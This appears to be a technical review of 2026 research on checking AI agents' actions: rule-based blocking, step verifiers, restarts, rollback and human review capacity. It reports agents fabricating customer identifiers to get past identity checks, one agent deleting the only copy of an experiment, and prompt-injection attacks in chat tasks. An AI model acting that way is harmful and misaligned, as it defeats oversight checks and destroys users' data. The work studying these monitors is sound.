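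A model extracted rules from the policies, but 37% of the rules for the airline policy and 13% of those for a retail policy did not work as written. In one case, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a ban on every tool, including the login tools, until the user had logged in. Code can find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs.

This comparison does not catch a rule that runs properly but reverses the policy. Under one telecom policy, agents had to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the extracted rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

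After these repairs, the share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The 66.3% figure assumes that every change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several announced changes, the figure is 36.8%. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before, but it completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without the rules. That increase could be due to chance, as could a small drop in the completion rate on the retail tasks.

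Stricter rules can reduce task completion far more. Yu and colleagues also tested agents on workplace-chat tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agent reads. They broadened one rule to block messages and other changes aimed at any target the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57% to 14%. Many legitimate tasks also require the agent to act on a name or address it finds while reading.

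An agent that cannot find a permitted way to continue will fail the task even when every block is correct. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small open models on airline and retail tasks. Blocking stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks safely in most settings. The conversations also became longer and used more computation. The agents often made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check. A record to which the agent cannot add its own claims, like the one in NOMOS, should stop this, but the agent would still have to ask the customer for the real identifier.

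## Choosing which steps of an agent's work to check

An agent working on a software bug may take 40 or 50 steps, reading files, editing them and running tests. Ordinary code can check each step with very little computation. A language model has to read the history of the run before it can judge a step, which can take as much computation as the agent's own work. A developer who wants a model to do the checking has three options. The agent can do the whole task several times and a checker can pick the best run, a checker can compare several possible actions at every step, or it can compare them at only a few steps.

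Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, compare all three for coding agents and work out what each one costs.

### The cost of each option

Let *x* be the cost of the text the agent reads during a normal run and *y* the cost of the text it writes, so that the run costs *x* + *y*. Choosing among *n* finished runs then costs

*n*(*x* + *y*) + *V*,

where *V* is the cost of having a checker compare them.

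When a checker works on single steps, the agent proposes *n* actions at each checked step, the checker picks one, and the agent carries out only that one. Let *c* now be the share of steps that get this treatment. The cost is

(1 − *z*){*x*[1 + α*c*(*n* − 1)] + *y*[1 + *c*(*n* − 1)] + *c*(*x* + β*y*)} + *G*.

The three terms inside the braces are the costs of the agent's reading, the agent's writing and the checker's work. Extra proposals reuse a history that the model has just read. Companies that sell model access charge less for this cached input, and α is its price as a fraction of the normal price. The checker's writing costs β times as much as the agent's. *z* is the fraction saved if better actions shorten the run. *G* is the cost of deciding which steps to check.

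Suppose *x* = 0.8, *y* = 0.2, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the agent proposes three actions, and the checker is priced like the agent (β = 1). Suppose also the runs stay the same length and choosing the steps is free.

| Checks | Agent reads | Agent writes | Checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Every step | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 4% of steps | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
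| Between three finished runs | 2.40 | 0.60 | *V* | 3.00 + *V* |

Most of the extra cost of checking every step comes from the checker. If the checker were free, the total would fall from 2.56 to 1.56. Shorter runs could also offset the extra cost, but they would need to be 61% shorter to bring the total from 2.56 back to 1. The largest reductions Zou and colleagues measured were 17% for one agent and 19% for the other.

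### How SWE-Verifier picks its steps

SWE-Verifier is a 4-billion-parameter model trained from Qwen3.5-4B. It scores each action between 0 and 1 before the agent carries it out. If the score is above a cut-off, such as 0.2, the agent goes ahead. If it is lower, the agent proposes alternatives, SWE-Verifier scores those too, and the agent carries out the valid action with the highest score. As in the two-threshold rule, only doubtful cases need extra computation, but here it is used for new proposals instead of a strong check. The version with the best results first writes a checklist for the proposed action, then scores the action against it in a second call.

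To train such a model, Zou and colleagues needed examples of better and worse actions in the same situation. They began with 500 successful runs by two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, they had weaker and stronger models propose five actions and dropped near-duplicates. They then restored the state of the run at that step, carried out each remaining action, and recorded what happened. GPT-5.6 read the history, the actions and their results, wrote criteria for judging them, and scored each action.

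The small model learned from about 30,000 of these scored actions. In use, it has to score an action before anyone knows the result, so it was also trained to predict what each action would do.

One example shows why a checklist may matter. An agent had to correct a function that mistook one kind of code repository for another. Two of the proposed edits would have fixed the reported cases, but each would have broken behaviour that the project's tests protected. The scoring model scored one of these edits highest when it had neither the results nor a checklist, and the other when it had the results alone. With both, it gave the highest score to rerunning the reported cases before changing anything, the action the researchers preferred.

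### Results on 500 tasks

Zou and colleagues tested the options on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agents. Costs are multiples of the cost without checks, and the ± figures show the spread across repeats.

| Checks | MiniMax: solved (%) | Cost | DeepSeek: solved (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47 ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60 ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
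| Choosing among three runs | 75.85 ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30 ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.27 ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67 ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, by untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.40 ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53 ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Chosen steps, by SWE-Verifier | 77.20 ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27 ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

SWE-Verifier requested alternatives at about 3.5% of steps. It raised MiniMax's score by 1.73 points, or about nine tasks out of 500. That is only slightly more than the spread of the unchecked runs, so chance could explain much of it. The researchers had also picked the cut-off for MiniMax using 202 of the same tasks. The gain was almost as large for DeepSeek, which is a fairer test because they did not tune the cut-off for that agent.

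Three other versions of the small model also beat the unchecked runs on both agents. One of them triggered a request for alternatives at 0.45% of MiniMax's steps, or about one step in every five runs, and MiniMax still solved 76.93% of the tasks. To produce that gain, about a hundred checks would have had to turn a net seven failures into successes, so part of it is probably luck. Differences this small are even less certain because some faulty patches pass the benchmark's tests.

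The difference in cost is much clearer. Taken at face value, the figures put the cost of each extra task DeepSeek solved with SWE-Verifier at about 8 ordinary runs, and the cost of each extra task solved by choosing among three finished runs at about 190.

These figures leave out the cost of running the small checker, which reads the history and scores a proposed action at every step. If the checker cost 5% as much as the agent for the same text, one call per step would add about 0.05 to the total. The best version makes two calls per step, which would raise its cost for MiniMax from 1.09 to about 1.19.

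Choosing among finished runs failed here because the checker could not recognise the correct ones. At least one of MiniMax's three runs was correct on 82.20% of the tasks, but the checker's choices scored barely better than a single run. A checker trained for the job may do better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a model of the same small size, trained on annotated failures, reached 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified by choosing among finished runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 75.8% choosing from the same runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the small model reached 90.2% and Gemini 84.3%. But the agent still has to complete every run before the checker can choose.

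Checking every step can also work. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a checker that chose among nine proposed actions at each step raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on customer-service tasks from 48.7% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's on command-line tasks from 49.8% to 54.3%. These agents failed about half the time to begin with, so they had more to gain. At the prices in the earlier example, nine proposals at every step would cost more than three times as much as an ordinary run, even if the checker were free.

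### Which steps to choose

Checking every step can make an agent less successful than not checking at all. On the 202 tasks used for tuning, the agent solved 68.48% without checks, 72.28% when one version of SWE-Verifier intervened at fewer than 1% of steps, and 67.16% when that version chose the action at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the training examples differed more from one another than several proposals from a single agent do, so the verifier learned to spot bad actions but not to rank similar ones.

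SWE-Verifier was built after experiments with checks at different stages of an agent's work. At each checked step, MiniMax-M2.7 proposed five actions and chose among them itself. Without checks, the agent solved 75.5% of the tasks.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While making the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
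| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While finishing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Checks near the end gave the best results and cost the least, while checking every fifth step gave worse results than not checking at all. But each result comes from a single run through the 500 tasks, and the best and worst differ by only eight tasks. The costs also exclude the separate model that identified the stage of each step.

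An agent can go wrong at the end of a task by submitting something different from what it tested. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent had to correct how an astronomy library reads units of measurement, which required regenerating a second file. In all four runs the agent found the repair and its tests passed, but in two of them it left the regenerated file out of its submission.

Late checks cost more than the formula predicts. With five proposals at 4% of steps, the formula gives a total of about 1.08 at the example's prices, but the measured cost was 1.29. The formula uses the same cost for every step, but the history that must be read grows as the agent works. If it grows steadily, reading it at the end costs about twice the average.

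Checks at regular intervals are not a bad idea in principle. Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval for a chain of steps in which a failed check means redoing the work since the last one. A rough version of the calculation takes the cost of a step as 1, the cost of a check as *v*, and the chance of an error at each step as *e*. Checking every *k* steps then costs about

1 + *v*/*k* + *ek*

per step, which is lowest when *k* = √(*v*/*e*). If a check costs as much as a step and one step in a hundred goes wrong, the best interval is ten steps. If a check costs four times as much, the best interval is twenty. If its cost is proportional to the amount of work it covers, waiting saves nothing and every step should get a check.

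In experiments with GPT-6 Astra where a program checked each stretch of work, Zhao and colleagues correctly predicted the best interval between checks at every check price they tried. But their calculation assumes that all steps are equally risky and that an error stays until a check finds it, and neither assumption is true of most agents.

### Errors that agents correct by themselves

Agents often notice their own mistakes a few steps later. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and had reopened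 the airline's page three steps later.

The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Recovery usually took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

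Duan and colleagues also measured how often an agent that had recovered from one error recovered from another. It did so 76.0% of the time when the new error was of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5% of the time when the type was different, such as a wrong file path after a wrong field. The agent may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error may simply be easier to fix.

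Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete tasks. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those on which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those on which they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of this difference.

A checker would therefore do best to intervene only in errors that the agent will not fix. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to identify these errors, using up to five steps of history. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found 64% of the errors that would persist, and 72% of its warnings were right. They did not intervene in any runs, so they could not test whether acting on the predictions would help.

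### When a correction spoils a good run

Even an accurate checker can do more harm than good when it interrupts a run. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a checker that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure during a run, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% at best. GLM-4.7 lost at most about four percentage points.

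Suppose a share *p* of runs would fail without help. If interventions rescue a share *R* of those and spoil a share *D* of the rest, they help only when

*p* > *D*/(*R* + *D*).

In a pilot with household tasks in a text-based simulation, *R* was 12% and *D* was 56%, so interventions could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed on 89% of the tasks. In the full test, warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Where interventions spoil more runs than they rescue, Vasudev and colleagues recommend choosing among finished runs, which does not disturb the agent's work.

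SWE-Verifier avoids some of this disruption because the agent never sees criticism and only the chosen action goes into its history. When Zou and colleagues told the agent about the checker and asked for varied proposals, the agent's success rate fell by five to six points.

A correction may work best at a step other than the one with the error. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) restarted 1,864 agent runs on simulated phone apps, household tasks and online shopping. They restarted each run from every step except the last, adding a single correction each time, which produced about 82,000 new endings. They used four kinds of correction, including advice based on past failures and a next action written by a stronger model.

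In the phone-app runs that could still be saved, the step that a judge marked as the first error usually came in the last third of the run, but corrections helped most in the middle. Correcting a step that the judge marked as wrong helped less than correcting one that it marked as right. The signals that best identified failing runs were also poor guides to which step was best to correct.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured effect of each correction and limited how often it could disturb successful runs. The monitor raised scores by 7.8 points on average. Its main drawback is that each new agent and type of task needs its own set of reruns to produce the training data.

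### Diagnosing an action before it happens

Ordinary code can detect some faulty actions. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks whether a typed command has valid syntax, names an installed program and uses only options that the program accepts. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands, taking about 2.5 milliseconds per command. It also flagged 10.0% of valid commands, or 7.0% when it did not judge the most ambiguous options.

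All the false alarms came from the check on options. If only 1% of commands were invalid, about 12% of the flags would be right even at the lower rate. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warning about a doubtful option. These checks can run at every step, but they pass any valid command, even one that deletes the wrong file.

*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect actions that are valid but unhelpful. The researchers build a network from past runs, in which each point is an action and each link records what the agent observed between one action and the next. A small trained model places the agent's recent steps in this network and gives the proposed action one of six labels. The labels include a repeated action, an illegal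 action and an action whose precondition is missing, such as trying to clean a plate before picking one up. If the label indicates an error, the agent receives a warning and proposes another action.

On household tasks, the model chose the right label 64% to 70% of the time, compared with 16% to 34% for LLM judges without examples. Across four sets of tasks and three agents, the warnings raised the share of tasks completed by 14.69% on average. The agents were fairly small, older models such as GPT-4o mini. Even warnings from the inaccurate LLM judges helped in most cases, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider. The method also requires many past runs on similar tasks.

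### Before the action, but not always at the end

The work on SWE-Verifier, unaided recovery and diagnosis before execution agrees only in part. SWE-Verifier and the network of past runs both use a small model to examine every proposed action before it happens, and ask the agent for more work only when the action looks doubtful. Duan and colleagues' results support limiting the extra work to doubtful actions, since the agents corrected about half of their errors themselves. None of the three supports running a compute-intensive check at fixed intervals.

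Together they suggest keeping the checks that take the most effort for actions the agent will have no chance to correct, such as submitting the work, deleting a file or sending a payment. An error in the middle of a run may disappear within three steps, since the agent can still notice it. No experiment has yet directly tested this rule for choosing checks.

Li and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that late checks are always best. A correction in the middle of a task leaves the agent time to use it, whereas a check on the final action can only replace that action. Whether middle or late checks help more probably depends on the kind of task, so a developer has to measure it. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot on 50 tasks, run with and without interventions. That is enough to reveal a loss of 26 percentage points, or 13 tasks, but a gain as small as SWE-Verifier's would be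 less than one task.

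## Repairing a fault or starting again

When a checker finds an error in a long piece of work, the system can respond in three ways. It can patch the faulty part and leave the rest alone. It can roll back, discarding the work after a chosen point and continuing from there. Or it can restart, abandoning the run and starting again with the remaining budget.

Suppose an agent planning a trip books the hotel for the wrong night at step 8 of 30. If nothing else depends on the date, changing it is enough. If the train and restaurant bookings depend on it, the agent has to go back to step 8 and redo the plan from there. If the agent misread the destination at the start, little of the plan is worth keeping. Changing only the wrong step saves the most work, but any fault in the part the agent keeps will remain in the repaired plan.

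### Changing only what is wrong

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair an agent's plan while keeping the steps that the results have confirmed. The agent first writes down what it needs to find out and which tools it will use. Every three rounds of tool calls, it compares the results with the plan. If they conflict, it looks for the earliest step that the evidence doesn't support, keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. It accepts the new plan only if it judges the change an improvement. Before answering, it checks the whole plan against every requirement in the request.

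On travel-planning tasks, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 35.2 to 53.7 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 86.0 to 89.3. On shopping tasks, it raised Opus 4.6's success rate from 50.8% to 55.8%. The rate rose to 98.3% when the benchmark's own program listed the requirements the agent had missed, without showing how to meet them. As in Tyen and colleagues' tests, the main difficulty was finding the faults.

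Zhang and colleagues also compared repair with replanning, using the same diagnosis for both. Repairing the existing run scored 5.6 points higher than planning again from the original request. The final check matters because a plan can consist of sound steps and still go over the total budget. Removing this check lowered scores by 13.3 points on average, more than removing any other stage. Removing the regular comparisons with the plan lowered them by only 4.2 points.

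*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) finds the step to repair by experiment. For each step of a failed run, it has a model propose three small corrections. It substitutes each one, works through the later steps again, and tests whether the final answer is now right. If several corrections succeed, it keeps the one that changes the least text. Across four sets of tasks, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

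Rewriting the whole answer sometimes repaired more runs than making small corrections. On short Python programs, Self-Refine, which lets the model rewrite its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of the failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, which makes small corrections. On school mathematics problems, CausalFlow repaired 52.4% of the failures, but it requires the agent to write its work as separate labelled steps, which had lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs only brought accuracy back to its original level.

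The correction prompts also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-research questions on which the system had repaired only 21.9% of failures. In real use nobody has the right answer, so the method suits tasks with a reliable test, such as coding.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to written reasoning. One model lists the facts and constraints in the question without seeing the reasoning, so a violation in the reasoning cannot lead it to omit a constraint. A second model then translates the reasoning into steps, each of which is a calculation, assumption, deduction or conclusion. Code repeats the calculations and tests any constraint it can evaluate, and a model judges each deduction separately. If a check fails,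 the original model receives a report of which step is faulty and why, then tries again. The loop runs at most five times.

With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking in every role, success on 300 robot-planning tasks rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. On 30 competition mathematics problems it rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, a gain of two problems. On family-relationship puzzles, where code can test little, VeryTrace scored 70.0%, and a simpler method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions scored 70.3%. The model receives the question and the error report but isn't required to keep the steps that passed, so some of these repairs may have been complete rewrites.

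### Locating the first mistake

Local repair requires finding where the fault began, and models do this poorly in long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, human annotators marked the first mistake in agеnts' runs of up to 200 steps, and six large models then tried to find the same steps. The best model picked the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 came within three steps 48.7% of the time.

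The first mistake is worth looking for because mistakes tend to come in series. In software work, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. But in about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Software agents also solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake that was marked, so the label alone doesn't show how much harm a wrong step did.

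### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this by resuming failed runs from many points. They define the *prefix value* of a run at step *t*, *V*(*t*), as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with its remaining steps. At the start, *V* is the agent's usual success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is zero. The drop in *V* at a step shows how much the agent's chance of success fell there.

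The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified eight times each, with a limit of 100 steps per run. Shen and colleagues chose failed runs on the 21 issues that it had solved two to six times. They left out issues that the agent almost never solved because its chance of success on those was already too low for any step to reduce it much.

To rebuild a past state, the researchers started a fresh copy of the project, repeated the agent's recorded commands in order, and compared each output with the original. They saved a snapshot every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. At each snapshot, they gave the agent its recorded history and ran it from there eight times, with new random choices each time. The project's tests determined which continuations succeeded.

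When the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between two snapshots, the researchers tested points in between until they had narrowed the drop to one step. They then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. They also looked for the *point of no return*, after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%, and ran at least 16 continuations before and after each step that a model judge had labelled as a cause of the failure. All this took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, or 15,576 for the 47 runs in the study.

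In one run, the agent had to correct the spacing in a plotting library. After step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6, it wrongly decided that the fault was in a different part of the code and searched for that part. After step 6, it succeeded in none of 32. The search changed nothing in the project, but the agent had committed to the wrong explanation. Three of the judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated that explanation in full, and the fourth blamed step 49, where a test passed.

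The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, and they gave 188 answers on the 47 failed runs. In 26 answers they found no mistake, and in the other 162 they blamed a particular step. In 107 of those 162 (66%), the agent's chance of success did not drop at the blamed step, and it dropped by 20 points or more in only 9. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, the one with the largest drop, and 43 named a step after the point of no return. The two GPT-6 models also flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

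A human annotator flagged only one of the same ten successful runs. But when the researchers tested ten of the steps this person had blamed in failed runs, five showed no drop. Recognising a good run and finding where a bad one went wrong seem to be different skills.

These measurements are rough and can easily miss a small drop, because with 16 continuations on each side, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, with no clear decisive step. In simulations, even the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The figure of 7 in 188 therefore partly reflects the difficulty of defining a decisive step. The rarity of large drops at the blamed steps is stronger evidence that the labels are a poor guide to where a run went wrong.

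The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, and most often the agent was only reading something at that step. Zhang and colleagues found a similar delay between an error's cause and its appearance in failed travel plans. In all 27 plans that contradicted a tool's result, the wrong value first appeared when the agent assembled the final plan. In 20 cases, resuming the failed run from successive steps let them locate the point where the error became unavoidable, and in 14 of these that point was in the middle of the run. Fixing an error where it becomes visible may therefore leave its cause in place.

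### When a fresh start is worth more

Shen and colleagues' restart rule compares two chances of success. If the agent has a budget of *B* steps and has used *t* of them, let *R*(*B* − *t*) be the chance that a fresh run succeeds within the steps that remain. The agent should restart when

*R*(*B* − *t*) > *V*(*t*).

Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 steps solves a task in half of its runs, and the successful runs are equally likely to take 40, 50, 60 or 80 steps. Its current run has only a 10% chance of success. After 20 steps, a fresh start has a 50% chance, because any successful run would fit into the remaining 80 steps. After 45 steps, only runs of 40 or 50 steps would fit, so the chance is 25%. After 65 steps, none would fit, so the agent should continue its current run even though it will probably fail.

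The researchers first applied the rule to their recorded data, restarting at the earliest step where a fresh start was better by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the expected success rate for the failed runs alone, then for a random run on the same tasks, successful or not.

| When the agent restarts | Failed runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
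| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| At the step GPT-6.1 Sol blamed | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At the step GPT-6 Astra blamed | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| At the step GPT-5.5 blamed | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| At the step o3 blamed | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always after step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at a judge's label lowered the overall success rate for all four judges. But on the failed runs alone, restarting at the labels from the two GPT-6 models worked slightly better than restarting at the measured points. Those labels lowered the overall rate because they would also have restarted most of the successful runs. The researchers measured prefix values only for failed runs and assumed that the measured rule would never interrupt a successful one. The rise from 0.44 to 0.57 depends on that assumption and is probably too optimistic.

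A second test did not rely on the assumption. For each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point, the researchers ran the agent from the beginning eight times with the remaining budget. It succeeded in 39% of these runs, compared with 26% when it continued from the restart points. In 13 of the 30 cases the restart point was step 0, so continuing was the same as starting again. The benefit of starting again was therefore probably larger than average in the other 17.

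A weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gained less from restarting. It solved the issues in 34% of its runs, compared with 68% for the first agent, and nearly half of its runs reached the step limit. In the calculation from recorded data, restarting at the measured points raised its success rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 13 for the first agent. Restarting helps little if the new run is also likely to fail or run out of steps. Restarting at the judges' labels lowered this agent's success rate too, by 3 to 13 points.

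Running 331 continuations to decide whether to restart once is impractical. Even a reduced version of the procedure needed 147, and an agent could attempt the whole task many times with the same amount of computation. Prefix values are therefore useful mainly as a standard for testing predictors that need far less computation. Any comparison must also include the computation the predictor uses. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) does this for a controller that decides how to use several worker models, counting the controller's and workers' calls against the same budget.

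### Small models that predict failure

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to predict whether a coding agent's run will fail. The model reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. Its training data included each run's final result and, as a measure of progress, the share of relevant tests that the code passed partway through. The model starts monitoring after step 20 and stops a run only after several warnings. It adds less than 1% to the computation.

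The user sets the share of successful runs that the monitor may wrongly stop. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs and saved 20.4% of all tokens, compared with 11.4% for a simple limit on the number of steps. Without a second attempt, the agent loses about 3 successes in every 100 runs, but each resolved issue still takes about 16% fewer tokens. The same monitor saved 15% to 16% of the tokens of three other agents, including Gemini 3 Flash.

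Scout, the small model that chose among finished runs in *Locating Hidden Failures*, judges each step of a run. On failed runs, the researchers rewarded it mainly for the share of correct steps it passed multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught, so that passing or flagging every step would earn nothing from this part of the reward. Scout found the first mistake more accurately than the large models.

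The first mistake may be the wrong thing to predict when deciding when to restart, though, because the blamed steps in Shen and colleagues' study rarely coincided with a large drop. Scout's developers did not use it to trigger restarts. Wang and colleagues' monitor is closer to what the restart rule requires, because it estimates whether the current run will succeed. The rule also requires the value of a fresh start with the remaining budget, which the monitor does not estimate.

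### What to keep from an abandoned run

A restart can keep some of the earlier work. When Wang and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm, the system lets the agent finish its current edit and saves the changes. The new run starts without the old history, but the agent can view the saved changes and apply or discard them. The prompt describes them as unverified. The researchers did not give the new run a written summary of the old one because summaries tended to lead it into the same faulty reasoning.

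The paper compared this with a restart that kept nothing, at a false-alarm rate of about 25%. The monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, 80 of which would have succeeded. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages for Qwen3.6-27B, which resolved 66.6% of the issues without a monitor.

| | Nothing kept | Edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs lost (of 80) | 22 | 7 |
| Failing runs rescued (of 114) | 23 | 33 |
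| Issues resolved | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

When nothing was kept, the losses cancelled almost all of the gains. Offering the old edits rescued more failing runs, but it helped even more by limiting the damage from false alarms. Each extra issue resolved took the equivalent of about eight ordinary runs, roughly the same as with SWE-Verifier on DeepSeek.

Wang and colleagues also tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 criticised the agent during the run, without a restart. This raised the score of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4%, about as much as restarting with the old edits did. But it lowered the score of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%, and restarting with the old edits was clearly better for that agent.

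This seems to conflict with PIVOT, where repair did better than replanning. The difference probably depends on what the agent got wrong. In the travel plans with contradictory values, the agent had retrieved the right facts but combined them wrongly, so replanning would waste good work. In the software runs, the agent often adopted a wrong explanation early, and continuing with the same history kept that explanation in its context. It seems sensible to correct an isolated wrong value, and to consider restarting early when the agent has misunderstood the task.

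Passing on a diagnosis can also help if the agent keeps following it. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports customer-service tests in which retrying alone repaired about 27% of 83 failed banking tasks, while the paper's full system repaired 59%. The system traces the failure back through the decisions that depended on one another, has a model state the cause, and puts advice at the start of the next attempt. In a version that gave the advice only once, 71% of runs were still following it after five tool calls and half after thirteen. Adding reminders during the run repaired a further 12% of the failed banking tasks.

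### What rollback requires

Rolling back an agent requires restoring the state in which it was working. Deleting the later part of a conversation is easy, as in the short rollbacks during generation, but an agent's commands also change files and databases. Shen and colleagues could rebuild 70 of the 94 runs they tried (74%). The others included commands that gave different output each time, such as random identifiers or lists in a changing order. In half of these runs, the first mismatch came by step 17.

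The researchers dropped any run in which an output differed, after allowing for harmless variation such as dates. A company might tolerate more differences, or save snapshots while the agent works to avoid repeating the commands. But these agents worked in isolated copies of a project with no network connection. If an agent changes a record in another company's system, restoring a snapshot of the agent's own files will not undo the change.

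The second condition is that the agent's actions can be undone. *Locating Hidden Failures* counted 65 unsafe actions across its runs, 75% of them irreversible. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The final result didn't show the loss, so a check on the outcome would not even have triggered a rollback.

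If an agent has already sent a payment when the system abandons its run, restarting the task may send the payment again. A restart therefore also requires a record of completed external actions that survives the restart, and a way to reverse those actions where possible, such as a refund.

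## Directing human review to where it matters

Some outputs still need a person to check them, such as a contract that has to say what the client wanted. Human review is often the most expensive check. The reviewer does not know whether an output contains an error, where it would be, or what it would look like, and so has to read everything with equal care, even though most of that reading finds no errors.

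If reviewing one output costs *c*, a share *p* of the outputs are wrong, and the reviewer detects a share *d* of those, each caught error costs on average

*c*/(*p*·*d*).

Suppose a clerk spends ten minutes on each record at $60 an hour, so *c* is $10, and catches 80% of the errors. At an error rate of 5%, each caught error costs $250. At 0.5%, it costs $2,500, or almost 42 hours of reading. A tool that cuts the clerk's time per record by 20% lowers this to $2,000. Giving the clerk records that are ten times as likely to be wrong lowers it to $250.

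### More output than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double code changes per engineer. Proposed changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

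The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of changes grew so much that people still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, but the number without a human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

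A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it. Developers also did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, so the missing reviews might have caught few problems. He and colleagues caution that the share of reversed changes does not capture many defects or hard-to-maintain code.

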